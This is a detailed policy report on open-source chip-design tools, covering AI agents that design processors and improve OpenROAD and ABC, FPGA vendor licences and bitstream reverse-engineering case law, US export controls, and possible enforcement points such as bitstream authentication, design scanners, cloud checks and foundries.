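AI can help open tools in two ways, by replacing expert users and by improving the software. The best example of an AI user is Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the agent a 219-word specification for a simple 32-bit RISC-V processor and told it to use OpenROAD. In 12 hours, without human help, it produced several versions of the processor, each with a complete layout.

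The agent began with a written design and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the processor cycle by cycle. It then wrote the Verilog, tested each module, and ran whole programs on the simulated processor and on Spike, a reference simulator for RISC-V. When the results differed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause. In one case, it found that the processor still executed instructions it should have discarded after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent used OpenROAD's timing reports to shorten the slow paths.

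The fastest version has a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz target, and takes up 2,809 square micrometres without its caches. Its score on the CoreMark benchmark roughly equals that of a cheap 2011 laptop processor. But the layout uses ASAP7, a process that no factory offers, so the speed is only calculated and cannot be compared with the 62 MHz Basilisk reached in silicon.

Krishna and colleagues also describe poor engineering decisions by the agent. It once equated fewer dependent lines of Verilog with a shorter critical path, as if the code ran line by line. It also tried to redesign the whole pipeline when a simpler repair would have fixed the timing. Without an explicit limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced much slower processors. Krishna and colleagues expect such systems to keep needing experienced architects.

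That processor dates from December 2025. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an updated agent, using models released in April 2026, could handle tasks 80 times as large. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator for running language models, with 5,129 floating-point units. The design runs at 125 MHz on a large FPGA and would occupy 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16-nanometre process. Neither target is open, since the FPGA is an UltraScale+ and TSMC's kit is confidential. The agent greatly reduced the expert labour needed, but the team still needed permission to use the kit.

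### AI agents that rewrite the tools

An agent can also change the source code of an open tool. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (Ghose, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads OpenROAD's code and research papers, plans a change, writes it and tests it on real designs. The system rejects changes that cause new rule violations or make timing much worse.

One change shortened the wires by 2.1% on average across 12 designs, and by up to 6.0%, although it lengthened them slightly in two. It also let OpenROAD finish a design it had previously failed to route. Another change reduced the clock period of four larger circuits by 1.4 to 10.0%. A third cut power in all nine designs tested, by 8.5% on average, but made them 4.0% slower. This trade-off was much better for Ibex in SkyWater's process, which used 19.4% less power with a 4.4% longer clock period,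 than for the AES core in ASAP7, which used 1.9% less power and became 9.8% slower.

Synthesis has more room for improvement. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) used agents at Nvidia to rewrite parts of ABC, which had 1.2 million lines in their version. After each change, a formal check confirmed that the new ABC still produced circuits with the same logic as the originals. The agents then tested it on a large set of benchmarks, which took two to three hours per round on 87 servers. The AI model cost about $2,400 in total.

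The new code improved the combined score for area and delay by 8.3% over a version of ABC that already included recent academic methods, and by 24% over standard ABC. Most of the 24% came from those existing methods. The agents were good at adjusting and combining known techniques, but their attempts at entirely new algorithms often crashed or failed the logic check.

Yosys's disadvantages in the *ForgeEDA* comparison multiply to 1.77 × 1.20 ≈ 2.1. If the whole 24% gain carried over to those designs, the product would fall to about 1.6, which is a substantial improvement for a few thousand dollars but would not close the gap. *From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration* (2026) describes two more attempts, one agent that adapts OpenROAD's global router to each design and another that evolves placement algorithms.

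### The vendors' own AI

Outsiders cannot rewrite Synopsys's or Cadence's source code, but the vendors can use agents on it themselves, and they have decades of experience with customers' designs. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model for chip design. According to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), OpenAI gets a licence for Synopsys's tools to develop the model, and the companies will share revenue. Engineers will give the model a goal, and agents will run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat until they have a verified result for an engineer to review.

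It is too early to measure the effect. The agreement could widen the gap, because it combines a leading AI developer with software that already produces smaller and more efficient circuits. But agents may also make it easier to leave a vendor. Krishna and colleagues expect them to reduce the work of switching tools, since the agent has to learn the new commands instead of the engineer. AI seems likely to narrow the gap in ease of use faster than the gap in circuit quality.

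### What an independent team could design today

A small team without commercial software could design a microcontroller, a sensor interface or a security chip at 130 or 180 nanometres and expect it to work at tens of megahertz. The chip would probably need 1.5 to 2 times the cell area and two to three times the power of a commercial design. The extra area and power may hardly matter for a few thousand chips that run from a wall socket, but they would matter more for a battery-powered product or one that sells in the millions. A processor that runs Linux is also realistic now that Basilisk's source code and scripts are public, although it would still take experienced engineers.

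The same team could make a simple but weak AI accelerator. If an 8-bit multiply-accumulate circuit takes the area of 700 small gates, roughly 1,600 would fit in the area of Basilisk's 1.14 million gates of logic. At 80 MHz, they would perform about 0.13 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, a third of what the Kintex-7 480T can do at 200 MHz, so an independent team would do better to buy the FPGA for AI work. An Nvidia B200 performs 2,250 trillion per second, and matching that would take about 17,000 Basilisk-sized chips, even ignoring the limits of their slow memory link.

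At 12 to 28 nanometres, open tools can probably lay out a modest digital chip, though with a larger area penalty and perhaps some manual repair of design-rule violations. The design team would need a confidential process design kit, licensed memories and interfaces, and a foundry willing to check and make the design. No one has shown that open tools alone can produce a competitive data-centre accelerator.

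## Can licences or export law stop the open tools?

Yosys, nextpnr and OpenROAD don't check for a licence key, so a vendor or government that wanted to stop people from using them would need legal grounds. Vendors' licence agreements can make it risky to document a new chip's bitstream format, because that work relies on the vendor's software. The agreements give vendors little legal power over someone who only downloads the finished database. US export rules don't restrict published software. The government could change those rules, but copies of the code already exist all over the world.

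### What the vendors' licences forbid

The table compares Lattice Semiconductor's *Software License Agreement*, revised in October 2024, with Xilinx's 2026 agreement and Microchip's December 2025 licence for its Libero design suite.

| | Lattice | Xilinx | Microchip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | no deriving the software's source code | none of the software or of the data files it generates | none of the software, and no using it to derive "logic structures" or "architectural concepts" |
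| Where customers may use the output | Lattice chips | Xilinx chips | Microchip chips and products that contain them |
| Benchmarks | no publishing results | no publishing results | no running them |
| If the law gives users more rights | EU rights still apply | the law prevails | the user must notify Microchip first |

The Xilinx wording comes closest to banning bitstream research. A bitstream is a data file that the software generates, and a bit database makes it readable. (The agreement formally covers only a documentation viewer, so Vivado's own terms may differ.)

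Lattice's ban is narrower and appears not to cover fuzzers, which examine the software's output without trying to recover its source code. But another clause lets customers use the software and its output only to design configurations for Lattice chips and to program them. A fuzzer's test designs are configurations for Lattice chips, but most are never meant to be run, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the clause allows them. Users must also declare that they have no connection with any company whose main business is FPGA simulation or synthesis software. This declaration names Cadence and Synopsys, and might well cover YosysHQ, the company behind Yosys.

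Microchip's licence is the strictest of the three. Users who have a legal right to reverse-engineer the software must first write to the company, which may then do the work itself or negotiate terms. nextpnr doesn't support any Microchip FPGAs, though the licence may not be the reason.

The benchmark clauses may help to explain why so few people have published comparisons between open and vendor tools.

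A customer who breaks the Lattice or Xilinx agreement loses the licence automatically, and the vendor can ask a court for an injunction, but neither remedy removes a published bitstream database from the internet. Someone who has never installed the vendor's software has not accepted its terms. The issue does not arise for GateMate chips, because their maker, Cologne Chip, offers a "license-free" toolchain itself.

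### The Lattice clause of June 2020

Lattice once tried a more explicit ban. Shah, who had documented the ECP5, was downloading Lattice's new Propel development kit when he noticed an unfamiliar clause in its licence. As he quotes it in BCS Open Source Specialist Group's *FPGA vendor Lattice acknowledges value of open source community* (2020), the licence granted no right to use the software "for reverse engineering a bit stream format or other signaling protocol" of any Lattice chip.

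Lattice's website and the licence for Diamond, one of its design suites, already banned reverse-engineering the software, but according to Hackaday, an electronics news site, the company had apparently never mentioned bitstreams before. Propel did not directly affect the chips that open tools supported at the time, but Shah worried that Lattice might put the same clause in all its licences, which would have ruled out the usual way of documenting new chips.

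Hackaday reported the clause on 5 June 2020, and Lattice withdrew it about eight hours later. In a statement printed in Hackaday's *Lattice Drops EULA Clause Forbidding FPGA Bitstream Reverse Engineering*, the company thanked the open-source community for pointing out the restriction and said it wanted to "not hinder the creation of innovative open source FPGA tools". Shah credited the community's lobbying for the withdrawal.

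Lattice had commercial reasons to give way, but the law did not require it to. Small companies had designed popular boards around its chips because open tools supported them, and each board sold meant another sale for Lattice. A vendor with fewer hobbyist customers, or one under government pressure, could add such a clause and keep it.

Hackaday pointed out that the clause only refused permission to use Propel for reverse engineering and did not make reverse engineering itself illegal. Hackaday knew of no precedent for a licence that barred customers from using a tool to reverse-engineer the maker's products. However, a court had already enforced a limit on what customers could do with a vendor's bitstreams.

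### Altera v. Clear Logic

Clear Logic made cheap replacements for chips from Altera, a leading maker of programmable logic. Customers designed a circuit with Altera's software, tested it on an Altera chip, and sent the bitstream to Clear Logic. Clear Logic used that file to make an ASIC by a laser process that took a few weeks and rarely went wrong. A conventional conversion started again from a high-level description and could take months.

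Altera sued Clear Logic, and a jury found for Altera on every claim. In *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic Inc* (Hug and Rymer, 2005), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld $30.6 million in damages, $5.4 million in interest and a permanent injunction.

Part of the case concerned Altera's software licence, which since 1999 had let customers use the program only "for the sole purpose of programming logic devices manufactured by ALTERA". Altera accused Clear Logic of inducing its customers to break that agreement. Clear Logic replied that the clause covered the program but not the files it produced. The court disagreed, holding that if a customer creates a bitstream with Altera's software and someone uses that bitstream to program a Clear Logic chip, the software has been used to program the chip.

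The court also rejected Clear Logic's argument that federal copyright law overrode these state-law claims. Copyright law overrides state claims that merely duplicate it, but the court held that this dispute was about how people used the bitstream, which copyright does not cover. Clear Logic also objected that Altera was misusing its copyright in the software to control the market for chips. The court refused to consider this because misuse is a defence against a claim of copyright infringement, and Altera had not claimed infringement.

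*Altera and Software Licensing* (2005), a post about the ruling on the law blog Madisonian, concluded that Altera now had a licence under which it in effect "owns" whatever its customers produce. A Xilinx engineer argued instead, in *Xilinx Legal*, a forum thread begun by Lesea (2006), that Altera had restricted the use of the bitstream without claiming to own it. This reading is closer to the court's reasoning.

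The ruling in Altera v. Clear Logic does not readily apply to a bitstream made with open tools. The court found that Altera's customers had made valid contracts, relying on the fact that nobody could create a bitstream with Altera's software without accepting the licence. People who use Yosys, nextpnr and `icepack` accept no such terms. They also load the result onto a chip bought from the vendor, whereas Clear Logic was taking sales away from Altera.

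The ruling is more of a threat to the research that produces the databases. Fuzzers need the vendor's software, so whoever runs them has accepted its licence. If the licence forbids that use, the vendor could sue the contributors who ran them. If a project publishes instructions for running the fuzzers, the vendor could also accuse it of doing what Clear Logic did, inducing others to break their licence agreements. No vendor seems to have tried this against IceStorm, Trellis or X-Ray. Even a successful lawsuit would do more to stop new research than to withdraw databases that people have already copied.

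The case also concerned the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a chip's physical layout, and the jury found that Clear Logic had copied the arrangement of logic groups on Altera's chips. One engineer in the Lesea thread found this odd, since a fixed chip leaves out the configuration memory and should need less than a sixth of the transistors. The Act allows a company to copy a layout to study it and to use what it learns in an original design, but the jury decided that Clear Logic had not done this. This part of the ruling matters to anyone who manufactures a chip that accepts another company's bitstreams. It does not threaten software that only writes bitstreams, because the software copies no layout.

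### The right to study a program

Under the EU's software directive, a licence cannot stop anyone entitled to use a program from observing, studying and testing it to learn the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while running it in ways they are entitled to. Maló relies on this right for his Spartan databases, and his method fits it well because he compared the files that ISE wrote and did not decompile the program. EU law also permits decompiling, but only where it is indispensable for making another program work with the original, and only for the parts that are needed.

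A dispute over statistics software shows that the outcome can depend on where a case is heard. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of a program from the American company SAS, studied how it behaved, and wrote a compatible one. The SAS licence allowed only "non-production" use. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SAS could not use its licence to stop a customer from studying the program in this way. It also ruled that copyright in a program does not cover what the program does or the format of its data files. A bitstream is arguably a data file of this kind.

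SAS also sued in the United States, where an appeals court found in 2017 that World Programming had broken the licence, including its ban on reverse engineering. The court upheld a judgment of about $79 million for the breach and for fraud in obtaining the software.

American copyright law allows a fair amount of reverse engineering. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed a games company to copy and disassemble Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that worked in Sega's console. The court called this fair use, an exception to copyright, because the company had no other way to learn what it needed. Bitstream researchers can usually avoid copying the vendor's code.

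An American who runs fuzzers has more to fear from the licence than from copyright. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed it, and the judges in the Altera case cited that decision with approval. Europeans have more legal protection. Microchip's demand for advance notice is probably unenforceable in the EU against someone who only observes the program. Lattice Semiconductor's agreement applies Singapore law to customers outside the United States but expressly preserves rights that EU law protects.

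### Why export controls leave published code alone

The US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most "published" software and technology. Software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting the code on a public website is enough.

This puts Yosys, nextpnr and OpenROAD outside the controls that apply to Synopsys and Cadence. Huawei is on the Entity List, but it can download OpenROAD without anyone applying for a licence. The 2022 control on software for gate-all-around transistors and the 2025 letters to vendors did not change the exclusion. If OpenROAD's developers added support for gate-all-around transistors and posted the code, that code should be free of control too.

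The exclusion covers only what is public. Export rules still apply when a company sends a Chinese customer its own unpublished version of OpenROAD or a foundry's confidential design kit. Since October 2022, separate rules have restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, even with some products that are not under export control.

### What a government would have to change

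To control open design tools, BIS would have to add an exception to its definition of published software. It could probably do this by regulation, without a new act of Congress, as it has for other kinds of file. Some published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code is public, and developers who use non-standard cryptography must notify the government. Since 2020 BIS has also controlled files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online.

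Chip-design code would be harder to define. The same version of Yosys can synthesise a student's LED counter or part of a missile's guidance system, so a rule based on what the software can do would cover university courses worldwide. Such a rule would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The government may still regulate such code but must justify doing so.

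The closest proposals so far concern RISC-V, the free instruction set that Basilisk uses. In 2023 several members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to act on China's use of it, and one of them wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. The Commerce Department replied in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. The organisation that maintains the standard had already moved to Switzerland, partly because its members feared American trade restrictions. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Kleinhans, 2022) mentions another proposal, by American politicians, to require a licence for every sale of EDA software to China. Even that requirement would not restrict the open tools unless the definition of published software also changed.

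The encryption program PGP is also a precedent for trying to control code that has already spread. It spread abroad in 1991, and American customs officials investigated its creator, Phil Zimmermann, for three years before dropping the case. In 1997 PGP's supporters exported the source code of a later version as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Norway scanned them.

Chip-design code is easy to copy because developers keep it in Git, where each full copy normally contains the project's whole history. FreeBSD packages nextpnr, and Cologne Chip offers open tools from Germany. A new American rule could still slow future work, because OpenROAD depends on American money and a small group of specialists. Developers elsewhere could continue from their own copies, perhaps with AI agents doing some of the programming.

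### Kleinhans's case for restricting and funding at once

Kleinhans, then at a German think tank, argued that governments could restrict commercial EDA software for the most advanced chips while funding open tools for older processes. He said a chokepoint requires an indispensable product that very few companies control and newcomers find hard to make. Commercial software for the most advanced chips fits that description. He thought open tools would serve different customers, such as makers of industrial, automotive and medical chips, and would not weaken the big three vendors' position in advanced chips.

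He gave three reasons why newcomers would find it hard to catch up. EDA companies typically spend more than 35% of their revenue on research, so they need large sales. Engineers dislike learning new programs. Foundries have to work closely with each toolmaker on every new process, so they prefer to deal with only a few. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, had $84 million in revenue in 2021, about an eighth of Synopsys's revenue in China.

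His forecasts have held up well so far:

| Kleinhans's forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No Chinese company will offer a competitive full set of tools for leading-edge logic chips this decade | Empyrean and Primarius cover only part of the work at 7 and 5 nanometres |
| Chinese suppliers will gain sales for older processes and single design steps | the big three's share in China fell from over 90% in 2019 to around 80% in 2025 |
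| Open tools will not match commercial ones this decade | open tools typically need 1.2 to 2 times the cell area |
| Foundries will not open their leading-edge design kits this decade | the finest open kit for a real production line is at 55 nanometres |

The fall in market share may be smaller than it looks, since Kleinhans already put the 2021 share at 80% to 90%. The decade also has four years left.

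He was less accurate in expecting the October 2022 controls to hold Chinese factories at 14 nanometres or above, which would have forced Chinese toolmakers to work with TSMC or Samsung on anything finer. The Chinese foundry SMIC made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2023, so the toolmakers have a domestic partner for at least one advanced process.

AI agents may also weaken two of the three barriers. They reduce the work of learning new tools, and Yu and Ren's agents improved ABC for about $2,400 in AI costs. The third barrier is access to foundry data, and AI agents cannot get a foundry to share it.

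Governments have continued to fund open tools, as he recommended. DARPA's money for OpenROAD ended in 2023, but the National Science Foundation now supports the project's management. The European Space Agency backed the work that extended nextpnr to NanoXplore's NG-Ultra (ESA, 2025). A second set of tools lets engineers cross-check a design, which is valuable for a chip that nobody can repair in orbit.

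### Do open tools help rivals?

Critics of sharing would say that American taxpayers are funding a substitute for the product their government wants to restrict. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this argument about RISC-V, which he said China was using to get around American dominance in chip design. The same argument applies to OpenROAD, because Chinese developers can study its code, train engineers on it and build products from it without paying for the research.

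The division between old and new processes is also less firm than Kleinhans suggests. OpenROAD has produced layouts for 12- and 16-nanometre processes. Most outsiders can't use it for those processes because the design kits are confidential, but a Chinese foundry can give its kit to any Chinese customer. The Chinese open toolset iEDA has already produced layouts at 28 nanometres.

Another objection is that open tools could reduce the vendors' income. Kleinhans quotes a Cadence blogger who worried in 2018 that they could take "a lot of revenue" even if they succeeded only on older processes. That revenue helps pay for research on the newest processes, so free tools for old chips could eventually weaken the companies that the export controls depend on.

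For now, open tools probably add little to what China's chip companies can already do. They can choose from at least 60 domestic toolmakers, and front companies can supply them with American software that makes better chips than OpenROAD. Open code would matter more if China lost access to American software for a long time, because Chinese toolmakers would need something to build on. By then they would already have copies of the code, and a new export rule could block their access to later improvements only by blocking the public's access too.

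## If design software is no longer a gate, where could rules be enforced?

A government that could not withdraw the open tools might instead require designers to use a licensed design program. Even if everyone complied, the program could not reliably screen out prohibited designs, because it is often impossible to tell from a circuit alone what it will be used for.

### What a circuit reveals about its purpose

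The main part of an AI accelerator is a grid of multipliers and adders that multiplies a matrix (a table of numbers) by a list of inputs. A very small version stores four numbers in two rows and takes two inputs. For each row, it multiplies the first number by the first input and the second number by the second input, then adds the two products. With inputs of 3 and 1, the same circuit can do three quite different jobs:

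| Job | First row | Second row | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics: turn a point by 90 degrees | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Radio: find half the sum and half the difference of two antenna signals | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2, 1 |
| AI: calculate two values in a neural network | 0.8, −0.3 | 0.1, 0.6 | 2.1, 0.9 |

The netlist is the same each time because the circuit reads the stored numbers from memory as it runs. A neural network also needs another step, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero, but graphics and radio circuits limit numbers in similar ways. The uses also overlap in practice. The Atlantic Council found FPGAs in both Nokia's equipment for AT&T's 5G network and AI data centres, and points out that one chip can serve several purposes over its life.

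A processor core is even harder to judge, because a checker that approves a small processor like Ibex in effect approves every program anyone later runs on it.

Some rules would be easier to apply. If a rights holder wants to stop people from copying a particular encryption circuit, software can test whether a new circuit always gives the same outputs as the protected one. No such reference circuit exists for AI accelerators in general, but a rule can also use something countable, such as the number of multipliers. American export controls on AI chips use performance thresholds, as Ansari notes. But designers can avoid a threshold by splitting the work across chips. Each output of a matrix multiplication depends on only one row of the first matrix, so ten chips can each handle 100 rows of a 1,000-row matrix, and each may stay below a limit that a single large chip would exceed. Designers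 can also disguise a circuit, for instance by building multipliers out of LUTs, which a count of hard multipliers would miss.

Researchers have worked on understanding netlists for two decades. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on the subject and criticised the field for overly idealised assumptions. They examined all 30 tools and datasets published with those papers and could reproduce the key results with only seven. GrammaTech's commercial tool *FVA* can recover a netlist from a bitstream and is designed to identify its functions and known circuit blocks. Such a program can help an expert study a suspicious design, but refusing designs automatically requires much higher accuracy.

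Ansari cites classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training in data centres with 95% accuracy. A netlist gives less evidence than a running machine does, but suppose a netlist checker were also 95% accurate on both legal and forbidden designs, and one design in 1,000 broke the rule. Out of 100,000 designs, it would catch 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and wrongly stop 4,995 legal ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the data-centre classifiers on users trying to fool them, and their accuracy would presumably be lower.

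### Chips that accept only signed files

A bit database lets anyone write a valid bitstream for a documented chip, but the chip can still reject it. With bitstream authentication, whoever controls the chip signs each approved bitstream with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key and uses it to check the signature before configuring itself.

Small numbers can show how RSA, a widely used signature scheme, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the file's digest, a short number calculated from its entire contents, is 4. The key holder calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. Anyone who changes the file changes its digest and needs the private key to produce a new signature. An attacker could work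 out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

Knowing what every bit in a bitstream does doesn't help anyone produce a valid signature or authentication code without the key, so bitstream authentication is one of the few controls that a complete open toolchain leaves intact.

At present, though, the customer usually holds the key. Product makers use authentication to stop others from tampering with their devices. Open tools may give customers more control over these protections. bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay by a hardware designer, describes Betrusted, a secure messaging device based on a Xilinx Spartan-7. The owner is supposed to inspect the device, generate secret keys inside it and then seal it. The designers thought they were close to doing all this with open software and the chip's built-in encryption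 features.

To turn authentication into a public control, a government would have to require chips to leave the factory with a regulator's or vendor's key installed. Chip makers can set permanent restrictions. Microchip's *FPGA Security Locks* distinguishes factory locks, which the company sets before shipping, from user locks, which belong to the customer. Where both cover the same function, either one can disable it.

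The regulator would then need a way to decide what to sign. Engineers may build dozens of bitstreams a day while they test a design, far too many for a person to review. Automatic approval would bring back the problem of working out a circuit's purpose. The key holder could instead sign anything from an approved customer, which would control users much as a licence key does. Careful human review is more realistic for a finished product, such as a car's driver-assistance system, that receives a new bitstream a few times a year.

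Such a rule would also take a long time to have much effect. The Atlantic Council reports that FPGAs often stay in production for more than 20 years. Millions of chips without a regulator's key are already in use, and buyers could turn to makers in countries without the rule. Researchers have broken some bitstream protections, so a locked chip would not be completely secure.

A less restrictive option is to let the chip load any file but record what it loaded. Microchip's FPGAs calculate a digest of their programmed contents. Microchip's *FPGA Programmed Content Integrity Checking* says this digest can later show whether the chip received the correct bitstream. An inspector could compare the digest with a list of approved designs. If the digest was not on the list, the inspector would know that the design was unapproved but not what it does.

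### Scanning bitstreams

A documented format also lets someone other than the vendor examine the circuit in a finished bitstream. *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs* describes an early scanner of this kind, which Gnad, Rapp and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built for the iCE40. They chose that chip because Project IceStorm had already worked out its format.

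Their scanner looks for circuits that misuse the chip's power supply. If two customers share an FPGA, one customer's circuit might disturb the other's circuit or pick up traces of its secret keys. Many such circuits contain a ring oscillator, a loop of logic without a flip-flop. For example, a LUT that inverts its own output switches between 0 and 1 as fast as the silicon allows.

The scanner uses an extended version of an IceStorm program to convert the bitstream back into a Verilog netlist. Yosys then searches for groups of elements that all feed back into one another, ignoring connections that pass through a flip-flop. The 8-bit LED counter would pass this test because its outputs return to its inputs only through flip-flops, which wait for the clock.

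All the checks took about two minutes on a design that used 62% of an iCE40 HX8K. Gnad and colleagues still needed Lattice's software to check the timing, so the scanner was not fully independent of the vendor. The scanner can also reject harmless designs, such as those that pass signals between two clocks.

Researchers at the University of Manchester built *FPGADefender* (2020) for Xilinx's much larger UltraScale+ chips. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) describes their later version, which can start from either a bitstream or a netlist in Xilinx's format. Besides loops, it looks for signals with unusually many destinations, forbidden ports and wires, switch settings that would cause a short circuit, and logic that could draw too much power. Each check produces a score, and the operator decides which scores are too high.

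The original program was too slow for data-centre chips. La and colleagues rewrote it in C++ with a faster method of finding loops:

| Test design | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| One oscillator on a nearly empty chip | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Medium design, about a third of the chip | 2 hours 37 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Large design that fills the chip | stopped after 30 hours | 1 minute 30 seconds |

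With Amazon's permission, the team also ran several power-wasting circuits on the company's cloud FPGAs, and they passed all of Amazon's checks. La and colleagues say their own scanning methods would have stopped every attack in the paper, but they already knew those circuits when they wrote the methods.

Later researchers disagree about how much FPGADefender covers. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022), a survey, says it scans memory blocks and multipliers as well as ordinary logic, and can find oscillators that simpler checks miss. *MaliGNNoma* (2024), which proposes a rival machine-learning method, says FPGADefender handles only a limited set of components and misses attacks that use sequential logic (logic with memory). Either way, someone has to keep a scanner up to date. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes a team that found circuits an early scanner missed, then revised the scanner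 to catch every harmful circuit known at the time.

La and colleagues think a comprehensive scanner is feasible because an FPGA has only a few types of element from which to build these attacks. That reasoning does not extend to rules about a circuit's purpose, because although an oscillator is recognisable from its structure, a forbidden accelerator may look just like a permitted radio circuit. FPGADefender already checks for forbidden ports, so a scanner could help enforce rules about specific hardware, such as a ban on using high-speed transceivers.

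How well outsiders can scan a bitstream depends on how well they know its format. FPGADefender uses an academic tool called BitMan to recover netlists from UltraScale+ bitstreams, but the open databases for those chips still lack the routing bits, and without them an inspector can't see the whole circuit.

### How cloud providers check designs

A scanner can enforce a rule only if people have to submit their files to it. Customers who rent an FPGA in the cloud may have to, but someone with an FPGA on their desk does not.

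La and colleagues describe how this worked on Amazon's F1 service in 2020. Customers could run synthesis and place and route on their own computers but had to upload the resulting netlist. Amazon checked that the file was complete, intact and compatible with its own part of the circuit, then ran Xilinx's design rule checks and generated the bitstream itself. Customers could load that bitstream onto a rented FPGA, but they had no access to the port that configures the chip. Amazon also monitored the chip while it ran. Alibaba, Huawei and Nimbix rented out the same Xilinx model under equivalent arrangements.

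Open tools do not get around this system, because a customer could know the bitstream format perfectly and still have no way to load a homemade file.

The checks were fairly weak. Xilinx had written its design rules to find mistakes, which is why the Manchester circuits got through. According to *MaliGNNoma*, providers such as Amazon mainly look for ring oscillators. La and colleagues describe checks for safety and compatibility, but none to determine what a customer's circuit was for.

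A provider also knows who pays the bill, how many chips they rent and for how long. Ansari thinks monitoring based on these records is possible today, and expects that governments could soon require providers to verify large customers' identities. A customer whose hundreds of FPGAs exchange data for weeks may be training a model, whatever each netlist looks like. The main weakness of this monitoring is that a customer can divide the work among several providers.

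Customers also give up some secrecy. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* points out that a provider that can check a design can also reverse-engineer it. Amazon accepted encrypted netlists, but La and colleagues say the encryption only made them harder to read. With a documented format, an independent inspector could scan the bitstream and give the provider only the result and the file's digest. The provider could then use the digest to confirm that it was loading the approved file, without having to study the design.

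### The foundry

An ASIC designer who uses only open software still has to send the layout to a foundry. The foundry knows who is paying and receives the geometry of the whole chip. It can refuse the order, or refuse any large chip that lacks a required control module.

This control is strongest where few factories can make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe how AI chip manufacturing is concentrated at TSMC, and CNAS says that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a small group of allied countries. Those countries could agree to require an on-chip control in every such chip, whatever software its designers used. At 130 nanometres, a designer has many more foundries to choose from, and China is adding capacity for older processes.

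The advantage may not last. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That is five and a half to eight years in total, by which time Ansari thinks manufacturing may no longer be so concentrated.

Foundries are also no better than design software at recognising a circuit's purpose. The American due-diligence rule partly avoids this problem by presuming that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

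Manufacturing is too early to check which circuits an FPGA will run, because the foundry makes the chip before the customer has decided what to put on it. A government could require a factory-set key at that stage, but the foundry never sees the circuits that people load over the next 20 years.

### Controls that rivals can inspect

Open tools could also make some controls stronger. Suppose the United States and China agreed to put a module in their AI chips that limits large training runs. Each government would want proof that the module did nothing else, such as leak data or switch the chips off during a crisis. If only an American company could inspect the design, China would have little reason to accept it.

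An open module would be easier to agree on because neither government would have to trust a closed program that the other might have altered. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the secure processor in their flexHEG proposal on an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Antmicro's *Adapting OpenTitan for open source FPGA prototyping and tooling development* describes a smaller version of OpenTitan for ordinary FPGA boards and efforts to build it with Yosys. Each government's engineers could then read the same source code, build it with their own copy of the tools and compare the results.

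The TKey, a commercial USB security key from the Swedish company Tillitis, already uses part of this procedure. It contains an iCE40 FPGA, and Tillitis (2022) publishes the circuit, the firmware and instructions for building them with specified versions of the open tools. The versions matter because a small change in the placer can produce a different bitstream from the same Verilog. Lublin's *Use tkey-builder:2; add hashes & checks for bitstream & fw bins* added the bitstream's expected digest to the project's files and an automatic test that compares new builds with it. Anyone can repeat the build and check the result against the digest, which will not match if even one bit differs.

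This shows which bitstream the published source code produces, but not which one is on the device a buyer receives. An ordinary TKey comes locked, so its owner cannot change the bitstream or read it back. Tillitis' *tkey verification* describes a program that has the device sign a random message and report a digest of its firmware. Tillitis says this confirms that the firmware and the device's built-in secret have not changed since the factory, but does not check the bitstream. People who want more assurance can buy a version with an empty FPGA, announced in Tillitis' *Today we’re announcing two new products*, then load a bitstream they have built themselves and lock it in.

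The TKey also has a way of dealing with altered programs that an on-chip control could copy. It lets any program run, but gives each one different secret keys:

program's key = digest(device secret, digest(program), optional user secret)

A modified program has a different digest, so it gets a different key and cannot authenticate as the original. An AI chip could use the same method to prove which version of a monitoring program it was running, without having the power to block other programs.

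Checking a finished ASIC is much harder. According to the bunnie studios essay, open hardware is no more trustworthy than closed hardware, because silicon has no equivalent of the digests used to verify software. Someone could alter the chip at the factory or replace it during delivery without changing the published design. To detect this, an inspector has to dissolve the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the images. Karadağ and colleagues say the equipment costs millions of dollars, and warn that academic methods are falling further behind modern manufacturing processes.

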